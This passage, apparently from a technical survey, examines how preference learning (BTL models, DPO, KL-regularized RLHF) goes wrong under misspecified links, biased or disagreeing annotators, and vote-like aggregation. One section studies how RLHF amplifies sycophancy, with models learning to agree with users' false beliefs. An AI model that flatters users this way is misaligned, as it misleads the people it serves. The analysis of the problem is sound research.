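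A version of this problem arises in language models because they use the same parameters for every prompt. Training that improves one kind of reply can make another worse, and the learned gaps influence which trade-off training makes.

### Policies held close to a reference

The usual penalty for leaving a reference policy is τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over the actions that the policy π takes. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty:

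π(a|s) is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · e^(r(s, a)/τ).

The policy's action probabilities depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, even when the policy can treat every context separately. If the reference policy takes two actions equally often and τ = 0.3, rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 give odds of e^(0.3/0.3), or 2.7 to 1. Squaring the rewards gives odds of e^(0.45/0.3), or 4.5 to 1, so the policy takes the better action 82% of the time instead of 73%.

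This raises the average true reward by 0.026, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference rises from 0.11 to 0.22. The objective that includes the KL penalty falls by about 0.006. The distortion is therefore harmful here only if the penalty represents a real downside, such as the risk of producing replies that nobody has checked.

Changing τ cannot correct the distortion for every pair. The two limericks should have odds of 1.4 to 1, but on the squared scale they have odds of 1.2 to 1. Raising τ to 0.45 restores the first pair's odds of 2.7 to 1 but lowers the limericks' odds further, to 1.1 to 1.

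The distortion can also change which action the policy takes most often. If the reference policy takes the action worth 0.6 80% of the time, the correct policy takes the better action 40% of the time, but squaring the rewards raises this to 53%.

### Telling a distorted reward from a wrong link

The plain BTL model can be wrong because the reward is distorted or because the link function is wrong. With a wrong link function, people's choices depend on the true reward gap, but they don't follow the logistic curve. The random flips in the previous section are an example, because they flatten the curve.

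With a wrong link function, a reward gap of 0.1 produces the same win rate anywhere on the scale, but with a distorted reward, the win rate depends on where the gap falls. On the squared scale, for example, replies worth 0.3 and 0.2 differ by 0.05, while replies worth 0.9 and 0.8 differ by 0.17.

In the clinic example, assuming the wrong link does no harm as long as the true link is increasing, symmetric and the same for both kinds of patient. People prefer b for the second kind of patient more often than they prefer a for the first, because the gap is 0.4 for the second kind and 0.3 for the first. The BTL fit may get the size of both gaps wrong, but it still estimates a larger gap for the second kind and so chooses b.

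Comparisons among three replies can show that the assumed link function is wrong. Suppose replies A, B and C have values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and people choose the better of two replies with probability 0.5 + 0.4g, where g is the difference in value. Then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Under the BTL model, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of A beating C equal the sum of the log-odds of A beating B and B beating C, so the first two win rates imply that A beats C only 84% of the time.

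Testing whether the log-odds add up can't reveal a distorted reward. If people compare h̄(r) with a logistic link, the log-odds do add up, and their choices are identical to those of unbiased people whose true reward is h̄(r). Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as questions with known rewards.

### What the fit recovers when no reward matches the data

When the log-odds do not add up, no set of rewards can reproduce people's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the BTL fit then minimizes the average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often people compare it.

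If some set of rewards matches the data exactly, the proportion of the data that comes from each pair does not affect the learned rewards once there is enough data on every pair. Otherwise, the learner must accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and the proportions determine which. Two datasets from the same people can then give different rewards if their proportions differ, even with unlimited data.

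This does not always change the order of the actions. If people compare every pair equally often, the fit ranks actions by their average win rate, and any increasing, symmetric link function gives better actions a higher average. A direct calculation shows that the order also stays correct with only three actions, however unevenly people compare the pairs, as long as the comparisons connect all three.

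With four actions, the order can change. In the previous section's example, where people compared only A with D, B with C, and C with D, flipped labels made the learner choose B over the better A. If people also compare A with B directly, and the other three pairs remain equally common, the learner chooses A once these direct comparisons make up more than about 5% of the data.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their result with simulated choices that no reward could match exactly. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted rewards, measured against the closest match, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the choices followed the BTL model, that average error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points. The fitted rewards ended up near the closest match in both cases, but in the first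 case even the closest match gave wrong choice probabilities.

The BTL model can fit preference data perfectly even if its rewards don't describe what people value. Pukdee and colleagues show that it does so whenever the preferred replies come from one source and the rejected replies come independently from another. A reply's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the first source to its frequency in the second. For example, a developer might take every preferred reply from a strong model and every rejected reply from a weak one. A reply that makes up 3% of the strong model's output and 1% of the weak model's gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, without anyone judging it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly finds that DPO shifts probability towards replies more common among the preferred replies than among the rejected ones, whether or not the BTL model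 holds.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

The choice of pairs can mislead DPO even when people follow the plain BTL model exactly. DPO represents rewards through the policy's probabilities, so a limited policy can express only some sets of rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when the policy can't express the true rewards, DPO finds the closest set it can express, again weighting each pair by how often people compare it.

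In one example, three replies have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first reply more likely only by making the second less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third replies, DPO learns that the first is better than the third and raises θ. This lowers the probability of the second reply, which is the best.

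With τ = 1, the average reward starts at 2. By direct calculation, it falls to 1.85 if people compare only the first and third replies, and rises to 2.17 if they compare all three pairs equally often.

Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with fitting a separate reward model and then choosing the policy that maximizes the penalized average reward. That method cannot leave the average reward lower than it started. Their alternative, AuxDPO, adds adjustable terms to DPO's rewards so that the rewards can match the data without moving the policy in the wrong direction. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

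### Bounds that separate the causes of error

A larger model can express more rewards, but under the BTL model no set of rewards can reproduce inconsistent log-odds. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this inconsistency with a quantity called triangle-curl. For each group of three replies, it adds the log-odds of A against B, B against C, and C against A, and triangle-curl is the average of the squared sums. Under the BTL model, every sum is zero. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.20, or about −0.50.

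Their upper bound on the excess loss, meaning how far DPO's average loss must stay above the lowest possible, has two parts. One reflects the limits of the model and shrinks as the network grows, while the other depends on triangle-curl and doesn't shrink. They also prove a lower bound proportional to triangle-curl when the log-odds are bounded, so the second part isn't an artefact of the proof. With finite data, the upper bound has a further term for estimation error.

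Wills and colleagues then use a standard inequality to turn excess loss into a bound on accuracy. They count a decision as correct if the trained policy raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the other. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss.

When the same three replies are compared equally often, the best BTL fit has an excess loss of about 0.0021. The inequality therefore limits the drop in accuracy to at most 6.5 percentage points, but the actual drop is zero because the fit ranks the replies in the right order.

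Triangle-curl can also be zero when the policy is wrong. In the clinic example, people who compare squared rewards with a logistic link follow the BTL model exactly, yet the learner chooses the worse drug. These bounds limit how badly the model predicts people's choices, but they don't limit how much true reward the policy loses.

### Following the majority without knowing the link

*Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids estimating gaps. Its learner makes a small random change to a policy's parameters, runs both versions, and asks people which outcomes they prefer. If most prefer the changed version, the learner moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. It then repeats the process with a new random change.

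The method works because a small random change raises the average reward when it points roughly uphill and lowers it when it points downhill, so knowing only whether the reward rose or fell is enough to make progress on average. *Sign-SZPO* (2026), a later version of the paper, keeps the method and adds tests on simulated robots.

The link function F must be increasing and smooth, with a positive slope F′(0) at zero. It must also be symmetric, so that swapping two options swaps their win rates. The average reward must vary smoothly with the policy's parameters. People compare batches of D outcomes from each policy by their average reward, and the learner collects N such comparisons before each of its T updates. The length of the gradient (how steeply the average reward still rises as the parameters change) is then at most on the order of

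√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters and H is the number of steps in a task, which is 1 for a contextual bandit. The last term, ε_D, is the gap in average reward below which the majority may favour the worse policy. It is at most on the order of H/√D.

Halving the guarantee's bound takes 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many comparisons per update and batches 16 times as large, for a total of 64 times as many comparisons and 1,024 times as many outcomes. With 6,000 policy parameters, a slope of 1/4 and all constants set to 1, reducing just the middle term to 1 takes about 580 million comparisons per update.

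A small gradient guarantees only that small changes to the policy no longer help much. The policy may still be far from the best one. The method also needs fresh comparisons at every update, so it cannot replace an offline learner that uses a fixed dataset.

#### When the majority prefers the worse policy

The term ε_D is necessary because a majority can favour a policy with a lower average reward. In Zhang and Ying's example, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability p; otherwise, it has a one-in-five chance of earning 5 and earns 0 the rest of the time. The second policy averages 1 + p, so it has the higher average reward whenever p is positive.

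At p = 0.2, the policies' average rewards are 1.2 and 1. Under the plain BTL model, people who compare one outcome from each policy prefer the better policy only 48% of the time, because the better policy usually yields 0. If they always choose the higher reward, they prefer it only 36% of the time. More decisive people therefore worsen this problem, although they reduce the number of comparisons needed to identify the majority preference.

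The better policy wins a majority only when p exceeds 0.28 under the BTL model, or 0.375 if people always choose the higher reward. The problem disappears if the link function is linear over the whole range of reward gaps, because the average win rate then depends only on the gap between the two policies' average rewards. Comparing larger batches of outcomes also helps. At p = 0.2, people who always choose the batch with the higher average would prefer the better policy roughly 70% of the time if they compared 25 outcomes from each policy, but they would have to average those outcomes accurately.

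#### Tests with the wrong link

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying trained simulated robots to run or hop using choices from 101 simulated judges. They compared the majority method with one of their earlier methods, which assumes a logistic link to convert win rates into gaps. The table gives the average final return, which is the total reward a robot collects in one run.

| Robot | True link | Method that assumes a logistic link | Majority method |
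|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah | Linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper | Logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper | Linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

The older method was slightly ahead when its assumption was right and fell behind when the assumption was wrong. Zhang and Ying explain that the method still moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The linear judges were also less sensitive to small gaps, by about a third on HalfCheetah and a fifth on Hopper, so noisier answers may account for some of the drop.

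These tests used only one pair of outcomes per update, far fewer than the theory requires. The majority method still performed well. Zhang and Ying suggest this may be because outcomes in these tasks vary little by chance.

A distorted reward would still cause errors in the majority method. In the clinic example under the BTL model, about 49% of choices favour drug a when people compare true rewards, but 52% do when they compare squared rewards, so the method would move towards drug a, the worse drug.

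### Recovering gaps with an unknown link

Finding the best policy close to a reference requires knowing how large the reward gaps are relative to each other, which the majority preference alone does not reveal. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) recovers these relative sizes from a fixed dataset without assuming a particular link function. It limits the policy's total KL divergence from the reference. Doubling every reward then leaves the best policy unchanged, so the learner needs the gaps only up to a common factor.

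A learner can work out the link between reward gaps and win rates if people compare three replies to the same question. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two gaps must be equal, whatever the link. The gap between A and C is then twice as large, so how often A beats C shows how people respond to a doubled gap. With enough triples whose gaps differ in size, the learner can work out the whole link. With only two replies per question, as in the chatbot example, it can rank the gaps across questions but can't measure their relative sizes.

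Kallus proves that the learned policy approaches the best one at about the usual 1/√n rate when the class of policies is simple. Richer classes slow the rate to n^(−1/3) or n^(−1/4). The proof requires that the class contain the best policy and that the comparisons cover the reference policy's replies. His fastest method estimates the link by regression while it trains the policy.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, he gradually replaced the logistic link with one that is nearly flat around zero. At the most extreme setting, an option ahead by 0.5 wins 51% of the time, but one ahead by 3 wins 99.9%. DPO got worse as the link became less logistic, while the regression method was best throughout. Results were similar in a small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, although the regression method was less stable there. A simpler method that compares pairs with other pairs was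 the steadiest of his alternatives to DPO.

Like the majority method, this approach can correct a wrong link function but not a distorted reward. If people compare squared rewards, the learner recovers the relative sizes of the gaps between the squared rewards. A policy within a fixed KL limit then moves too far on questions with good replies and too little on questions with poor ones.

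## Biases that reverse the order, and annotators who disagree

Under an order-preserving bias, the best action in each context still gets the best feedback. If the bias reverses the order, a worse action gets better feedback than the best one, and a learner cannot detect the reversal from the biased feedback alone.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose that in 5% of contexts people choose action a over action b 73% of the time. In one possible world, which we call the accurate world, a is better by 1 and people follow the plain BTL model. In the misled world, b is better by 1, but a shared misconception makes people choose a just as often. The two worlds are the same in all other contexts.

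Each possible dataset has the same probability in both worlds, so the learner chooses action a in the affected contexts with the same average probability q in both. Its average loss is 0.05(1 − q) in the accurate world and 0.05q in the misled world. These losses add up to 0.05, so at least one is 0.025 or more, however much data the learner has. Pessimism can't reduce this loss, because its penalty covers estimation error and the loss remains even when the learner knows every choice probability exactly.

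A learner that follows the labels loses nothing in the accurate world and 0.05 in the misled one. Tossing a coin in the affected contexts loses 0.025 in both. If the misled world has a probability of 10%, following the labels is better, with an expected loss of 0.005, but the learner can't infer that probability from the labels.

The same argument applies to the older rating model, in which each item has a constant bias. Suppose the polite reply about the Great Wall has an average rating of 0.9 and the correct reply 0.8. The true rewards could be 0.6 and 0.8, with a bias of 0.3 toward the polite reply, or 0.9 and 0.8, with no bias. With the same noise in both cases, the ratings are identical.

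Ji and colleagues exclude the first possibility by assumption, arguing that a real annotator's bias should not prevent them from identifying the best action on average. We can't test this assumption with ratings alone, because they would look the same if it were false.

A limit on the size of the bias is a weaker assumption that still helps. If no reply's bias exceeds 0.15 in either direction, a rated gap of 0.1 means the true gap is between −0.2 and 0.4. Choosing the higher-rated reply then loses at most 0.2, and if the rated gap were above 0.3, the higher-rated reply would be truly better.

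### Knowing where the bias is

Knowing which contexts are at risk helps a little. Suppose there are 20 equally common contexts, each with a gap of 1, and people may be misled in one of them. If the learner doesn't know which one, the best it can do is follow the labels everywhere, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.05. If it does know, it can toss a coin in that context and guarantee at most 0.025. To do better, it must learn whether people are misled there.

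The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes two worlds that differ only in a set of biased contexts. In its second theorem, Gaikwad claims that a learner can find the right policy if an oracle flags those contexts. The learner collects comparisons in the flagged contexts and uses the majority to decide which world it is in.

However, the two worlds as defined produce labels with the same distribution. Call the actions A and B. In the first world, A is better, and labels favor the better action with probability 1/2 + ε. In the second, B is better, and labels favor the better action with probability 1/2 − ε. Labels therefore favor A with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds, so a learner cannot use the majority label to tell which world is real.

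With 5% of contexts flagged, a gap of 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem bounds the loss at 0.005 after about 2,300 queries, but the true worst-case loss is at least 0.025 after any number of queries. The proof would work if the labels favored the better action in both worlds, but then the labels would have only ordinary noise and no bias to correct.

### Correcting biased labels with trusted ones

Labels from people who are not misled do distinguish the worlds. If trusted judges follow the plain BTL model, 11 of their comparisons from the affected contexts identify the better action with 95% probability. A learner that doesn't know where the bias is would have to sample about 220 contexts at random to get those 11. These numbers hold only if people are misled in all the affected contexts or in none. If the bias can differ from one context to the next, each context needs its own trusted labels, or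 the learner must assume something about how the bias carries over.

Measuring the bias can also let us recover the correct order. If an earlier study found that annotators add 0.3 to the scores of agreeable replies, subtracting 0.3 lowers the polite reply's score from 0.9 to 0.6, below that of the correct reply. This works only if the bias is the same size for the new question.

Trusted labels are usually scarce, so developers combine them with cheaper ones. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a small set of human labels alongside a large set from a language model. In the standard correction, the model also labels the pairs that humans labeled, and the differences between the two sets of labels reveal the model's average bias. Subtracting that bias gives an unbiased estimate, but however many model labels are added, the estimate's squared error can't fall below S/n, where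 n is the number of human labels and S is the part of their variance that the model's labels don't predict.

Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias in exchange for less variance. With unlimited model labels, the best strength for the correction is

w = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias. The remaining bias is (1 − w)B, and the squared error is wS/n. They apply this to the gradients that train a model, but the formulas also work for a single win rate. The table gives direct calculations for 100 human labels, assuming that both kinds of label have a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.6. Each entry is the typical error in the estimated win rate.

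| Bias of model labels | Model labels alone | Human labels alone | Unbiased correction | Best partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.037 |

A correction can reduce the error and still leave two replies in the wrong order. Suppose humans prefer the agreeable reply 49% of the time, and a bias of 4 percentage points raises the model's estimate to 53%. The best partial correction has w = 0.5 and gives 51% on average, so the order is still wrong. With 1,000 human labels, w rises to 0.91 and the average falls to 49.4%, which gives the right order.

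The learner must also estimate B from the same human labels. With 100 labels, the measured bias has a standard error of about 0.045, so a bias of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from none. Frankel and colleagues' method uses such estimates to adjust the correction during training. In their tests, it relied almost entirely on the model's labels when these were accurate and settled on a partial correction when they were biased.

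### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

An order-reversing bias can do more damage after the learner has fitted the reward, because training then pushes the policy toward whatever scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses this for prompts that contain a user's false belief. Under the usual KL penalty with strength τ, the trained policy's odds of agreeing with the user equal the original odds multiplied by

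(average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(r/τ) over correcting replies),

where r is the learned reward and the averages follow the original policy. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when this ratio is above 1. If the penalty is strong, the condition is simply that agreeing replies have a higher average reward.

Suppose the original policy agrees with the user about the Great Wall 20% of the time. The true reward favors correcting the user by 0.2, but annotators give agreement a bonus of 0.3, so the learned reward favors agreement by 0.1. Training then raises agreement to 40% at τ = 0.1 and to 65% at τ = 0.05. If the bonus were only 0.1, the learned reward would favor the correction by 0.1, and the same training would lower agreement to 8% and 3%. A policy that initially almost never agrees with the false belief changes little in either case.

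Under a weak penalty, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose one in ten agreeing replies gets a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and every correcting reply gets 0.3. Agreeing replies have the lower average, 0.1, so training at τ = 1 lowers agreement from 20% to 18%. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.2, training raises agreement from 20% to 47%.

The same reversal can happen with best-of-N selection, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. In this example, it cuts agreement to 7% at N = 2 but raises it to 87% at N = 100, because a large batch usually contains one of the rare high-scoring replies.

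The paper also relates the average reward gap to people's choices. If the model of choice is correct, agreeing replies get the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one are positive on average. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if an agreeing reply beats nine of ten correcting replies 60% of the time but beats the tenth only 1% of the time, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.1, so the correcting replies get the higher average reward.

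The researchers also tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They used a language model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each factual question, which was paired with a false belief. Public reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then increased agreement on the prompts where the reward favored it and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. These tests don't establish that annotators caused the problem, since a reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones could produce similar scores.

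The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate. In the Great Wall example, the penalty is 0.1 and agreement stays at 20%. Removing the whole bonus of 0.3 would lower agreement to 3% at τ = 0.1. The penalty therefore prevents amplification but does not recover the best policy. It also requires outside information about which prompts contain a false belief and which replies endorse it. The researchers did not test the penalty.

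They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, because that person shares any misconception in it. If so, having other people judge the replies would reduce the bias.

### Raters under strain

Working conditions could also create a shared bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that prolonged stress or distress changes what raters reward. They present a plan for testing this but report no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from workers who review harmful content, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot replies.

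A persistent shift in one direction would be a bias, even if raters work independently. Suppose that rested raters choose the correct Great Wall reply 55% of the time, and that strained raters add the bonus of 0.3 for agreement, which lowers their rate to 47.5%. Most of the pooled labels then favor the wrong reply only if strained raters supply more than two-thirds of the labels.

Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated. If any two raters' labels have a correlation of 0.05, 100 labels give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and collecting more labels can never give more information than 20 independent ones would.

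### When annotators want different things

The labels can also favor a worse action when no annotator is mistaken. Ji and colleagues leave open the case where annotators have different rewards. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a by 0.2 and 40% prefer b by 2. If the true reward is the average over annotators, b is better by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.68.

In the table, each person follows the BTL model with their own rewards, and the learner pools the labels. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to identify the majority choice with 95% probability.

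| β | a's share of wins | Learner's choice | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | b | about 2,400 |
| 1 | 38% | b | about 43 |
| 5 | 44% | b | about 180 |
| 10 | 53% | a | about 830 |

The learner switches from b to a when β rises past about 8. When people are indecisive, the majority often chooses b because its members barely care, while the minority still chooses b most of the time, so the pooled win rate reflects how strongly people feel. When everyone is decisive, each label shows only which action that person prefers, and a's share of wins approaches 60%. The logistic curve is nearly straight when β times the gap is small, so a learner can recover the average gap almost exactly from very noisy choices, but it needs many of them.

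Averaging people's rewards is a choice about whose interests count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical reason for averaging. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, and under mild conditions only a weighted sum of rewards ranks the actions the same way whatever those constants are. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person doesn't meet this requirement, because adding a constant to someone's rewards can change who is worst off. If everyone counts equally, the natural weighted sum is one with equal weights, which is equivalent to an average.

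### Hidden context and Borda counts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but that the learner doesn't see, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They show that even with hidden context, the average win rate determines the BTL ranking when people compare every pair equally often. They call this rate the Borda count, after a voting rule.

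Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer an answer without this information by 0.1, while the other 20% prefer one with it by 1. The answer with the information is better by 0.12 on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons if users always choose the answer they prefer.

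Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned order matches the order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every action, apart from some unusual distributions. People's reward gaps between any two actions are then symmetric around the average gap. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because a small group has a much larger gap than everyone else.

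In general, no method can recover the order of average rewards from such comparisons, because groups with opposite orders can produce the same win rates (the two-world argument). At β = 10, a wins 53% of comparisons both in a group where everyone prefers it by 0.011 and in the group split 60 to 40, where b's average reward is higher by 0.68.

With three or more actions, Borda counts can also favor a compromise that few people want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one-third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, at 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others. But it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them, so DPO ranks it first.

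Another of their examples has two equally common types of user and three replies. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 makes choices noisier but again helps, because DPO then ranks the reply with the highest average reward first. Raising the third reply's share of the data from 2% to 4% also changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority choice before fitting a reward. The learner then ranks replies by how many others they beat, another voting rule, known as Copeland's. This step also discards the size of each majority, which, when choices are noisy, carries information about how strongly annotators prefer one reply to the other.

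#### How much average reward can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio, dividing the best possible average reward by the average reward of the learned policy. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and each person follows the BTL model. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

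even with unlimited data. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 5 at β = 10. If people always chose the option they preferred, the unavoidable ratio would instead grow with the number of options.

Ranking by Borda count has a worst-case ratio between about β and a multiple of β². Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no allowed alternative beats more than half the time, comes close to the minimum. Its guarantee also holds when the policy must stay close to a reference, while the ratio for standard RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. With only two actions, though, Nash learning also follows the majority, so it would still choose a in the 60–40 example at β = 10.

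### What more informative feedback can reveal

Asking people the same question twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is unsure, that two equal camps hold firm views, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to pick. Letting people abstain identifies the last case. Lasting disagreement is twice the difference between how often two people answer differently and how often one person answers differently when asked again.

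In the split group at β = 10, two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time, but one person's two answers differ only 13% of the time. In the united group, where everyone prefers a by 0.011, both figures are 50%. Asking each person twice therefore distinguishes the two groups, provided that people don't simply repeat the answer they remember giving.

Repeated comparisons don't fully reveal how strongly the minority feels. Given the majority's gap of 0.2, b has the higher average reward only if the minority prefers it by more than 0.3. At β = 10, a person with a gap of 0.3 chooses b 95% of the time, so the learner must determine whether the minority chooses b more often than that. Repetition also can't expose a misconception that annotators share.

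If the learner knows each annotator's type and has a label from every type on every pair, it can recover the average reward. Shirali and colleagues construct a version of DPO that does this using only the pairs on which all types agree. These pairs are enough because, if the types answer independently, the log-odds that they all choose a rather than all choose b equal β times the sum of their gaps. For two equally common types with gaps of 0.2 and −2, the sum is −1.8, so the log-odds are negative at any β and the learner correctly chooses b.

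The drawback is that this approach wastes data. At β = 10, these two types agree on only about 12% of pairs, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent direct method of this kind can use the rest. Fitting a separate reward model for each type would use all the data, but training and storing the models takes more compute and storage. Shirali and colleagues can still partly correct DPO with only pairs of labels from the same person.

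Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden context without any information about the annotators. Their method learns a range of possible rewards for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with no record of which instruction applied. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. Scoring each reply by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A wide range is a warning sign, but anonymous labels can't show whether it comes from noise or lasting disagreement.

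Ratings measure intensity more directly. If everyone rates their own reward accurately on a common scale, the average ratings favor b by 0.68 in the 60–40 example, however decisive people are. But if each person gives 1 to their favorite and 0 to the other, a averages 0.6 and b averages 0.4, and the ratings no longer reflect intensity. Even an order-preserving bias that everyone shares can change which option has the higher average. In the earlier clinic example, if the two kinds of patient were two kinds of annotator and they all squared their ratings, the average would favor the worse drug.

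*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people how much they would pay for the reply they prefer. Reward estimates trained on these amounts had a mean squared error 56% lower than those trained on ordinary comparisons. The paper warns that amounts from different people may not be comparable. A wealthy annotator might offer more than a poor one for the same improvement, so averaging the amounts would give the wealthy annotator's preferences more weight.
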